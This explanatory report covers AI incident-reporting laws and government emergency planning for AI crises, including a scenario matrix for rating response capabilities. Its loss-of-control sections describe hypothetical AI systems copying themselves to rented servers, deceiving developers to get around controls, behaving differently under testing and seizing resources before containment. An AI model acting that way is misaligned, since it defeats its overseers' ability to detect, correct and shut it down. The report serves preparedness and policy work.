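Countries with high marks on the Global Health Security Index did not always perform well in the pandemic, which is a reason to treat such scores carefully. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored written policies, so a high score would not have shown whether Anthropic's filters were running on contractors' chats. The finding about unknown risks is harder to dismiss, because no one sets a threshold for a harm they aren't looking for.

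## 2024 to 2026: Governments regulate AI threats and begin to plan responses

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states turned parts of the companies' voluntary frameworks into law. Lawmakers mostly kept the companies' starting point, a list of severe harms, and also required companies to report incidents to the authorities. They wrote much less about how the authorities should respond.

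### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act gives four duties to companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarizes them as testing the models, assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Regulators presume that a company following the code is obeying the act.

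The code covers four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Parts of the code are close to a point scenario. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "non-state external threats" as attackers roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation and start with no inside access. A security team can test its defenses against such a group, but passing that test would not show that the defenses could stop a better-funded group.

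Companies that sign the code promise to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and in some cases to national authorities. The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
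| A serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights or a model that copies itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events and what the company has done so far. It must also include any actions the company recommends to the authorities, which may be the most useful part in an emergency. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

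The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, which has made it harder to tell which duties apply. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes two reporting duties. Article 55 covers the most advanced general-purpose models, while Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, leaves the Article 55 duty in place. It postpones the main high-risk rules for many systems until 2027 or 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The published text of the European Union's *Article 73* still gives August 2, 2026 as its starting date, but the article probably has little practical effect until the rules that identify high-risk systems apply.

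Digital Policy Alert reports that the AI Office gained new enforcement tools on that same date. The office also became the only supervisor of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This should at least make it clear which office supervises, for example, a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model.

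### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It focuses on models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or other serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

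Most of the triggers for a report require harm to have already occurred. In California, the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, according to Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Gomez and colleagues make a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act, whose definition of a serious incident nearly always requires actual harm.

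The EU's code is stricter than the act on this point because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights. But the code provides that the act's definitions prevail if the two conflict, so a company could argue that a theft nobody has yet exploited is not a serious incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Companies can only report incidents they notice, but an audit might catch lapses they miss, such as the 11 months when Anthropic's biological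 filters were off for some contractors.

The federal government has focused on seeing models before their release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days early. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to the legal publication Lawfare. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Officials can evidently act quickly when they find a legal tool, even one designed for another purpose. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which threats it covers or what officials would do if a model failed.

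### After the report arrives

A report is useful only if someone can check it, contain the harm and restore whatever has stopped working. The authorities that receive AI reports have some of the powers needed to do this. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers suit a dispute with a company that controls its model, but they are much less useful against a stolen copy on a criminal's computer, and they do not restore access to a hospital's records.

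Under SB 53, reports in California go to an agency that already coordinates emergencies, but the law does not let that agency order a company to shut down a model.

Reports are hard to check because nobody sees the whole incident. A developer may see a user getting help with a poison but never learn whether anyone was poisoned, while the hospital that treats the patients doesn't see the chat. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and consider it a reason to make reporting mandatory. It is also a reason for the agency that receives the reports to be in touch with hospitals and the police.

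The agency also needs qualified staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter said the AI Office should expand its safety unit to 100 people and its whole AI Act team to 200. They complained that nobody there had the job of studying where AI was heading.

CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, recommends that the US government build awareness of what is happening in AI, the ability to change policy quickly, and incident response. Mackenzie Arnold of the LawAI institute wants mandatory reporting with the power to investigate, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and well-defined government response capabilities. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) adds a requirement that developers make a case, before releasing a model, that it does not endanger national security. After an incident,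 a government agency would help change the developer's safety procedures.

### A chronic risk with no emergency plan

The UK's National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk (a long-term problem that gradually does damage) rather than an acute one (an event that calls for an emergency response). This makes sense for many effects of AI, such as lost jobs or declining trust in the news. It also avoids counting some dangers twice, since the register already includes cyberattacks, which AI can make worse.

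The classification matters because officials write reasonable worst-case scenarios for acute risks and use the National Capabilities Assessment to judge response capabilities against them. Without an AI scenario, officials don't have to assess whether the government could cut off a runaway model's computing power. A scenario for a cyberattack on the electricity grid would test the response to a blackout, but it might not test whether officials could reach an AI developer at night or interpret its model's logs.

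China took a different approach by listing AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics in its national emergency plan of February 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Listing a threat is only a first step, as the UK's experience with pandemic influenza showed, but it gives officials a reason to ask who would respond.

### Plans that start from a scenario

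Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) noted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the US National Preparedness Report did not include AI, and made an early attempt to plan for AI emergencies. For each of three threats, they described a plausible scenario, examined how the federal government could detect, prevent or respond to it, and listed the gaps.

In the first story, a company uses a new model to automate its research. The previous model had made research two to three times as fast, and the new one makes it ten times as fast. Competition discourages the company from slowing down, and eventually its staff no longer understand the experiments and lose control of the system. In the second, a foreign government steals a similar model, probably with the help of an insider. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and users get around its safeguards to develop a biological weapon.

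For the first scenario, Wasil and colleagues propose an emergency plan for the first 48 hours, in which the government stops development of the dangerous system, secures its weights, and brings together experts on AI and national security. Their later steps, which might include nationalizing AI development and negotiating a treaty with China, are much more speculative.

Their ten recommendations are less tied to the stories than one might expect:

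- **Detection:** regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, and resident inspectors inside the companies.
- **Response:** an emergency unit, written plans, regular drills, clear responsibilities for each agency, and quick communication with other countries.
- **Groundwork:** more expertise in government, and better protection for model weights.

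A hotline and drills would be useful in all three scenarios. Davis hoped to find such widely useful measures by planning with varied scenarios, but these three are not very varied. The first two involve the same model and almost the same company and society. None begins with an ordinary accident, such as a faulty AI system shutting down part of a power grid. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are only illustrations, but a planner who used just these three would learn little about restoring services.

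In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published by RAND in July 2025, Somani, Friedman and colleagues looked for gaps in detection, escalation and containment rather than following a single scenario. They found that governments and developers disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control and which signs would give the best warning. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently when tested. Anyone can also modify an openly published model without being monitored.

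Somani and colleagues want a shared definition of loss of control, standardized tests, and protected channels for employees who raise concerns. They also want developers to write escalation procedures, rehearse them, and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. Containment is the hardest of these because ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough. A government can list containing a runaway model as a response capability, but some of the necessary techniques may not exist yet.

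RAND has also rehearsed a government response in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, in which participants played a committee of senior US national security officials and recommended what the government should do. Such an exercise can show where officials would disagree, but not whether a shutdown would work.

### Deciding when an incident is an emergency

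Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gomez and colleagues tried to write escalation rules for many kinds of AI incidents. Drawing on public health, finance and nuclear safety, they reduced 27 possible criteria to eight and arranged those in a flowchart that gives each incident one of three results. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate internationally, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary.

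Three events lead directly to escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm: a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model. The precedent is a World Health Organization rule that requires countries to report even one case of smallpox.

Gomez and colleagues tested the flowchart on ten documented incidents. It escalated five, produced an alert for two and discarded three. It worked well for sudden, serious events such as a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code. It had more trouble with harms that build up. No single nonconsensual sexualized image from the Grok chatbot would count as an international emergency, but at its peak Grok's image generator was producing about 6,700 of them an hour.

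Laws that count each incident separately can miss widespread harm from a single cause. Suppose the same fault in a model seriously injures 40 people in each of five cities. The total is 200, but if the authorities treat each city as a separate incident, none reaches California's threshold of more than 50 people. Gomez and colleagues propose combining incidents that share a cause, as EU rules already require for computer failures at banks.

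Other harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An alarm triggered by any such harm would never stop, so Gomez and colleagues propose an alarm for abnormal changes, much as banks monitor fraud. If the normal rate were 0.07 percent and the tolerance were a quarter above that, the alarm would go off at about 0.09 percent. This could also help UK officials keep AI on the list of chronic risks while still defining when an emergency begins. But companies would first have to agree on what to count.

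The results depend more on judgment than the flowchart suggests. Neither the image incident nor the psychological harm reached the required severity in any single category under the numerical definitions. Both still ended in escalation because Gomez and colleagues judged the combined harm to be severe, though they admit other assessors might disagree.

The first step in the flowchart is also to check whether AI helped to cause the incident. The flowchart excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That test is reasonable for deciding whether to alert AI authorities. But doctors would treat the victims the same way whether or not the poisoner had used a chatbot, so emergency services should not have to wait for that to be confirmed before they act.

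### Powers and agreements prepared in advance

In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. It proposed a framework, based on the UK's approach to biological security, for anticipating, preventing, preparing for and responding to such crises. According to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Nathan Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, ministers could obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models during an emergency. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and the most important companies would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

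The center hoped its 34 proposals would become part of a British AI bill. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote them, told TIME that in a crisis officials might reach for existing levers, "pulling them and finding that they're not really attached to anything". He expects more dangerous models to be more widely available than he would like, and wants the government to prepare for that.

The proposed powers would work best on models that companies run on their own servers. A minister could order a company to cut off British users, but an order to the developer would not disable copies that people had already downloaded. The powers are still only a proposal, and in December 2026 Business Quarter reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill.

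In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international cooperation close to impossible in normal times, but that a crisis could briefly change this. The crisis might begin with frozen financial markets, a mistake by an autonomous weapon, or a model that escapes human control. They conclude that governments should have agreements, powers and contacts ready beforehand.

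Wilkinson and colleagues base their advice on the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks, and COVID-19. They found that governments responded best when they could use existing institutions and expertise. In another example from Chatham House, American officials drafted an amendment to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases years before countries agreed to it in 2016. Officials could likewise draft AI agreements now, settling the main obligations and including modules that they could adapt to the actual crisis.

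They also recommend:

- emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance, with oversight by courts
- teams of experts from allied countries' AI safety institutes, who could diagnose a problem and help to contain it
- private channels between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington
- ways for companies to pause a model or shut it down

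Three cases cannot show how often a crisis leads to better rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues concede that past crises have not done so reliably. Of their recommendations, a hotline or a team of experts could help on the first day of a disaster, while a draft treaty may be valuable a month later. Governments with little money or political support should probably start with the hotline and the team, which don't depend on guessing what kind of crisis will come.

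### The adaptation buffer

The most advanced models may provide some of the best warning. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between learning what these models can do and models with the same abilities becoming widely available. During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner notes that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but matching any particular level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on an expensive gaming computer within a couple of years. Governments can restrict access to the largest clusters, but they would need increasingly invasive surveillance to keep a fixed ability, such as help with a known biological weapon, away from everyone forever.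 Toner thinks such a policy would fail and endanger people's freedom.

She would use the time to strengthen society's defenses, for example by helping power and water companies improve their cybersecurity, screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for disease, and building up vaccine production. An early warning about one threat would therefore give society time to build response capabilities that are useful against several.

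Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers can clearly foresee a dangerous ability four months before a frontier model has it, and an open model matches it 12 months after that. Defenders then have 16 months to prepare. If upgrading the country's hospitals takes 18 months, attackers will have the ability for two months before the defenses are finished. Either forecasting the ability two months earlier or delaying the open model by two months would close that gap. If the open model instead appears only six months after the frontier model, defenders have ten months and the gap grows to eight.

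Toner supports both better forecasts and limited delays. She thought it was already clear that models would help novices make known pathogens, and she wanted work on defenses to start. Anthropic's promise to share biological advice with governments at its next threshold would take effect long after Toner wanted that work to start.

Having a buffer does not ensure that anyone has the money or authority to use it. Toner also warns that very rapid AI progress could bring several threats at once, leaving too little time to prepare for any of them. There would be almost no buffer if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

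### Harms that move faster than a response

For some harms, any response would come too late. Wasil and colleagues accept this about stolen model weights, because a government cannot recall a file after people have copied it, so they would put most of the effort into preventing the theft. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte file in about two hours and 13 minutes, while the EU code allows a company five days to report the theft. The report cannot stop the copying, but it may help officials prepare for what the thief does next.

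A loss of control could be just as hard to reverse. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system takes over significant resources before anyone notices. Toner says her argument does not cover this danger, because people have always adapted to new tools in the wrong hands but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. These are good reasons to keep capability thresholds and strong safeguards for the most severe threats, even in a plan otherwise built on general response capacity.

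Many irreversible harms unfold over time, and a response can do much more about these than about sudden ones. Nobody can undo the release of an engineered virus, but testing, isolation and vaccines could still determine whether it kills thousands of people or millions. Thieves who steal a model's weights may need weeks to use them, and in that time police could arrest them or a cloud company could refuse to run the model. OpenAI's framework, however, puts instantaneous and irremediable harms under one criterion.

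Speed is also a reason to prepare more of the response in advance. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* draws this conclusion, saying that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. One of the most useful preparations may be to make a shutdown less disruptive. An official who suspects that a model has escaped into a data center may hesitate to switch it off if hospitals and banks depend on the same machines. If the hospitals and banks can run for a few days without those machines, the official can give the order sooner.

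## August 2026: A capabilities-based method for AI crises

Wasil and colleagues had planned from only three AI scenarios, while the larger scenario sets of the US and UK governments included no AI crisis. In August 2026, Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues tried to fill that gap by building a library of AI crises and a method for rating what a government would need in each. They tried the method on a small part of the problem and present the results as a proof of concept. They did the work over a summer, without direct funding, in a program run by Arcadia Impact.

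### The case against ranking by likelihood

Governments commonly decide which disasters to prepare for by estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, then prioritizing those with the highest expected harm. Mengesha and colleagues call this "predict-then-act" and argue that it fails for AI because nobody can supply a usable probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in the next five years and would cost £1 billion, while an AI disaster would cost £5 billion. The expected cost of the flood is £10 million. If the AI disaster has a 0.1 percent chance, its expected cost is £5 million and the flood ranks higher. At a 10 percent chance, its expected cost is £500 million, 50 times that of the flood. AI experts' probability estimates differ by at least this factor of 100, so the ranking depends on which experts the ministry asks.

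British officials place acute risks on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The lowest likelihood level is below 0.2 percent and the second highest is 5 to 25 percent, so the two estimates for the invented AI disaster would be three levels apart. Officials look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious threats, which they expect to change faster. In January 2023, a member of a House of Lords committee complained that British planners rarely thought beyond two years and had "a bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023).

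AI is not on the grid. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about adding loss-of-control scenarios to the next register. Its minister Dan Jarvis replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the existing register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The guide published that July still classed AI as a chronic risk, but officials must now show how it could make acute events worse.

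British practice depends less on prediction than the phrase "predict-then-act" suggests. Officials keep stockpiles and response teams for consequences that many disasters share. They have also estimated the likelihood of a threat they can't fully specify, putting a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen at 5 to 25 percent. But they have a record of past pandemics to work from, and no such record exists for a model that takes over a data center.

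### Planning without predictions

Mengesha and colleagues draw on methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty. One of the best known is robust decision making, developed at RAND. Some of the thinking behind it came from an argument at RAND in 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands. Analysts who distrusted the organization's combat simulations challenged the modelers to forecast the war, since everyone knew which forces were involved. The modelers declined, saying that their models gave insight rather than predictions, and the skeptics wondered how useful that insight could be.

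Robust decision making is an attempt to answer them. RAND defined a robust option in 2003 as one that performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes running the usual analysis backward. Analysts begin with a plan, use a computer model to test it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for the conditions that make it fail. Then they change the plan and test it again. This is close to what Davis wanted the Pentagon to do.

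A water agency in Southern California used the method on a long-range plan it had written in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, and in about 120 it failed, meaning it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. The failures came from three conditions combined: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, a drop of at least 3 percent in the share of it that seeped into groundwater, and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water. Checking supply and demand every five years, and correcting the plan if the gap grew too large, reduced the failures to about 30, and adding some early investment in recycling and storage reduced them to 25. The agency could choose this plan without first agreeing on how likely a drought was.

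In another case, Congress wanted to know whether federal terrorism insurance would save taxpayers money. Two government agencies had concluded that the program would be expensive, but their answer depended heavily on a guess that, without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues varied that assumption along with 16 others and found that the program saved money under most plausible assumptions.

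RAND had computer models that could calculate a water bill or an insurance payment. Mengesha and colleagues keep the principle of testing against many futures, but there is no comparable model of what would happen to a country after an AI system escaped. The evidence in each cell of their table is therefore a person's opinion of the outcome.

### Building the scenario library

The library covers what Mengesha and colleagues consider the four most severe classes of AI threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological harm and cyber harm. Within each class they vary three features, each shown in the table as a yes-or-no question.

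| Threat class | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few people or organizations have access? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is that person or group authorized to use the AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorized? | Do only a few people or organizations have access? |
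| Cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few people or organizations have access? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three such questions have eight possible sets of answers, so four classes allow 32 combinations. The library is slightly smaller. Mengesha and colleagues report 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, but the difference is too small to affect the broad results.

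The questions help planners find cases they might not have thought of. The Pentagon's two standard wars would both have fallen in one cell of a table like this. In biology, "yes, no, no" could be a terrorist who deliberately makes a virus with a widely available model. "No, yes, yes" could be an authorized laboratory that uses a restricted model and releases a virus by accident. Police might stop the first, but the second calls for laboratory inspectors and a quick, honest report to the health ministry.

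A forum post, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, describes existing AI scenarios as "much more illustrative than comprehensive". Mengesha and colleagues similarly complain that earlier plans each cover one class of threat in depth and leave out the rest. That is a little unfair to Wasil and colleagues, who included both a biological weapon and a loss of control. But none of the earlier plans varied its scenarios so systematically.

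### Rating a response capability

The full list has 65 response capabilities, each a function applied to a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. A rater takes one capability and one scenario and answers five questions. The first three are yes-or-no gates, and the last two use three-point scales.

| Criterion | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no; after a no, the rater leaves the rest blank |
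| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the crisis? | Negligible, partial or major |
| Externalities | How much harm would using it cause? | Low, significant or severe |

A "yes" for "deployable" means that a government can manage without special preparation, so the capabilities to build in advance are those marked "no".

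The answers depend heavily on when the government acts, so the rater divides the scenario into points in time. At each point, starting with the earliest, the rater asks whether the need has arisen, whether a good-faith government that held the capability would know and agree that it should be used, and whether it could reach its target. The rater scores effectiveness, necessity and externalities at the first point where all three conditions hold.

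Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server at noon on Monday. The cloud company notices an odd bill that evening and calls the government. By Wednesday the model is running at three companies, and a week later it is on thousands of machines. The rater scores the effect of a cutoff on Monday evening, when the government first learns of the problem, rather than at noon, when the need arose. To decide whether officials could improvise a cutoff, the rater considers the last point before delay makes it less effective or more harmful. If that is Tuesday night, the rater asks whether a competent government with no special preparation could find the legal authority, the right contact and the technical staff in about a day.

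For each capability, raters also assume that the earlier capabilities it would normally rely on are missing and that the later ones are in place. In the example, they would rate the cutoff as if the government had no monitoring system of its own but could restore hospital computers afterward. This helps them judge each capability separately, but it also means that no rating describes a complete response.

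### Five rules for choosing

A government needs a decision rule to choose which capabilities to build first, because the ratings do not determine the order. *Robustness Metrics*, by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, compares 11 rules that work without probabilities. Five of the best known appear below, where u(i, j) is how well option i turns out in scenario j, and higher is better.

| Rule | Score for option i | Choose |
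|---|---|---|
| Worst case (Wald) | minⱼ u(i, j) | Highest |
| Mixed optimism and pessimism (Hurwicz) | α × maxⱼ u(i, j) + (1 − α) × minⱼ u(i, j) | Highest |
| Equal weights (Laplace) | Sum of u(i, j) over all scenarios ÷ number of scenarios | Highest |
| Least regret (Savage) | maxⱼ [best result in j − u(i, j)] | Lowest |
| Most scenarios (Starr) | Number of scenarios in which u(i, j) is at least some threshold t | Highest |

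In Hurwicz's rule, α runs from 0 for a complete pessimist to 1 for a complete optimist. Wald's and Savage's rules led to opposite choices in the ministry's break-even example.

McPhail and colleagues explain such disagreements by breaking every rule into three choices: whether to judge an option by its result, its regret or whether it meets a pass mark; which scenarios to count; and how to combine the values across those scenarios. Counting only the extreme scenarios makes a rule more cautious. The choice of rule can affect how two options rank only if each does better than the other in some scenarios.

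Mengesha and colleagues have ratings in words, so they apply tests to each combination of capability and scenario. A capability passes their no-regret test in a scenario if

applicable = yes, effectiveness ≥ partial, and externalities ≤ significant

Despite the test's name, counting the scenarios in which a capability passes is closer to Starr's rule than to Savage's. The test is also more lenient than its name suggests, since a capability can pass while causing significant harm. A second test identifies indispensable capabilities, which must be applicable, necessary and at least partly effective.

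### A small matrix

The following ratings are invented. A ministry is considering three capabilities and four scenarios, and each cell gives effectiveness first and externalities second.

| Capability | Runaway model | Attack on the power grid | Engineered virus | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate with AI developers | Partial, low | Partial, low | Partial, low | Partial, low |
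| Cut off computing power | Major, significant | Partial, severe | Not applicable | Negligible, severe |
| Restore essential services | Negligible, low | Major, low | Partial, low | Not applicable |

Under the no-regret rule, coordination passes in all four scenarios. Restoring services passes in two, the grid attack and the virus. Cutting off computing power passes only against the runaway model, because during a grid attack it would severely harm everyone else who relies on the same machines.

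For the worst-case rule, suppose the ministry believes that a runaway model would be the most harmful of the four events whichever capability it bought. Wald's minimum then always falls in the first column, and only that column counts. With 2 points for a major effect, 1 for partial and 0 for negligible, the ranking changes:

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Coordinate (4 scenarios) | Restore services (2) | Cut off computing (1) |
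| Worst case | Cut off computing (2 points) | Coordinate (1) | Restore services (0) |

The cutoff goes from last place to first. A ministry that could afford only one capability would have to decide which rule reflects its priorities, because the matrix doesn't determine which rule to use. If it could afford two, it should probably include coordination, which ranks in the top two under either rule.

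### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. With 28 scenarios, that covers 364 of the 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario. They acknowledge that expert time is the bottleneck. Completing the matrix would take up to 9,100 answers from each rater.

They found that governments would need many capabilities that they could not improvise:

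| Threat class | Needed but not improvisable |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| Biology | 38% |
| Cyber | 36% |

Mengesha and colleagues' chart plots the share of capability-scenario combinations in which the capability is needed, and the share in which it is both needed and possible to improvise. The gap appears to be the difference between the two, so its denominator includes combinations in which the capability isn't needed. For example, if the loss-of-control class has eight scenarios, its 13 capabilities make 104 combinations, and the gap is about 64 of them. Among only the combinations in which the capability is needed, the share that officials could not improvise would be at least as high as the figure in the table.

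Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them may in effect have nothing. If a response needs all 12 capabilities, and each independently works 90 percent of the time, the response works only 28 percent of the time (0.9¹²). Raising each capability to 95 percent brings that to 54 percent. The American plan for an anthrax attack had a similar weakness.

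The result warrants some caution because raters judged the capabilities one at a time. Twelve separate judgments that a response would fail without a given capability are weaker evidence than a rehearsal that tests what happens when one is removed. In a real crisis, officials might also find an imperfect substitute that a rater did not think of. At the other extreme, none of the 13 capabilities was rated indispensable in a power-concentration scenario called "Winning the AGI Race". Including the other 52 capabilities might change both results, and Mengesha and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds.

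They also separated scenarios that could threaten human survival from lesser global catastrophes. Nine of the 13 capabilities passed the no-regret test in at least one of the lesser catastrophes. The other four, which were for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure, were needed only in the existential scenarios. A minister who considers human extinction by AI far-fetched would therefore still have a reason to build most of the capabilities, but not the four for containment.

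The cheapest recommendations concern coordination, which passed the no-regret test and repeatedly appeared in the smallest sets of indispensable capabilities. Governments could name a lead institution for each class of crisis now, and check which people at AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators would actually take part in a response. An earlier paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), argues that such cheap work doesn't get done because the benefits of a more resilient system are spread across everyone, while the costs fall on the few organizations that do the work.

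### Who did the rating

The four coauthors who built the scenario library also did the ratings. They decided what would happen in each crisis and then what would help, so a mistaken belief about AI could affect both judgments. Two ratings at most are also too few to show how much informed people would disagree.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflect the raters' prior beliefs, especially where no government has ever acted. They drew the scenarios from published sources, and in their procedure raters record their interpretations, assumptions and uncertainties. They recommend having experts give their reasons before their scores, which would reduce the influence of prior beliefs but not remove it. Language models might provide more ratings, but only after researchers had checked them against human experts. A more immediate test would be to give the same 13 capabilities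 to emergency managers who had no part in writing the scenarios. If they also found a much larger gap for loss of control than for cyber harm, the result would be considerably more convincing.

The ratings also assume a generically competent government, so 38 percent is not an estimate of how far any real country is from being ready. Mengesha and colleagues agree that each country needs a separate audit of its capacity, partly because cutting off computing power is easier for a country that has the data centers on its territory. They suggest that the gap for biology is smaller because existing institutions can absorb part of the work, but the UK's experience in early 2020 is a reason not to assume too much of those institutions.

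Assuming that the government acts in good faith is a larger problem in power-concentration scenarios. If ministers are using AI to take illegitimate control, the people with the legal power to stop the system want to keep it running. Courts, legislatures or allied governments would then have to hold some of the capabilities, and a rating procedure designed for one well-meaning government does not identify which capabilities those are.

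### Equal weights and the choice of scenarios

Even without probabilities, the choice of scenarios can affect the ranking. Suppose the ministry in the invented example adds two more versions of the runaway model scenario, with the same ratings. Coordination now passes in six scenarios and cutting off computing in three, while restoring services still passes in two. Cutting off computing has moved from third to second, although nothing about the world has changed.

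Mengesha and colleagues concede that, without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios in the library determines the weighting. They omit weights because adding them would bring back the prediction problem they wanted to avoid. Equal representation is at least visible, and critics can add or remove scenarios and recount.

Research on water planning gives some idea of how much such choices matter. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* compares four ways of sampling conditions in the Colorado River Basin and finds that they produce different rankings of which water users are most robust. *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) finds that the choice of scenarios strongly affected the robustness scores but had relatively little effect on the order of the options. The second result supports using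 the AI matrix for a rough ranking instead of relying on exact percentages, though it comes from a single case study about a lake.

Mengesha and colleagues did their own check by comparing the library with five possible worlds for 2030 described by the UK's Government Office for Science. Every scenario could occur in at least two of the five, so they concluded that the capabilities they had identified were no-regret across the government's range of possible futures. That conclusion is too strong. Only 14 percent of the library fit a world called Slow Burn, so much of the preparation might go unused there, and a capability that is useful in two worlds can still be a poor investment in the other three. They call the comparison a first pass and acknowledge that the library fits a world of rapid AI progress better.

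RAND warned in 2003 that choosing a few scenarios to represent a complex future is "ultimately arbitrary", and that people prefer stories with one dramatic event to those in which small changes accumulate. A library designed for crises is likely to be biased towards dramatic events too. It is of little use to a ministry worried about a slow decline in people's ability to run essential services without AI.

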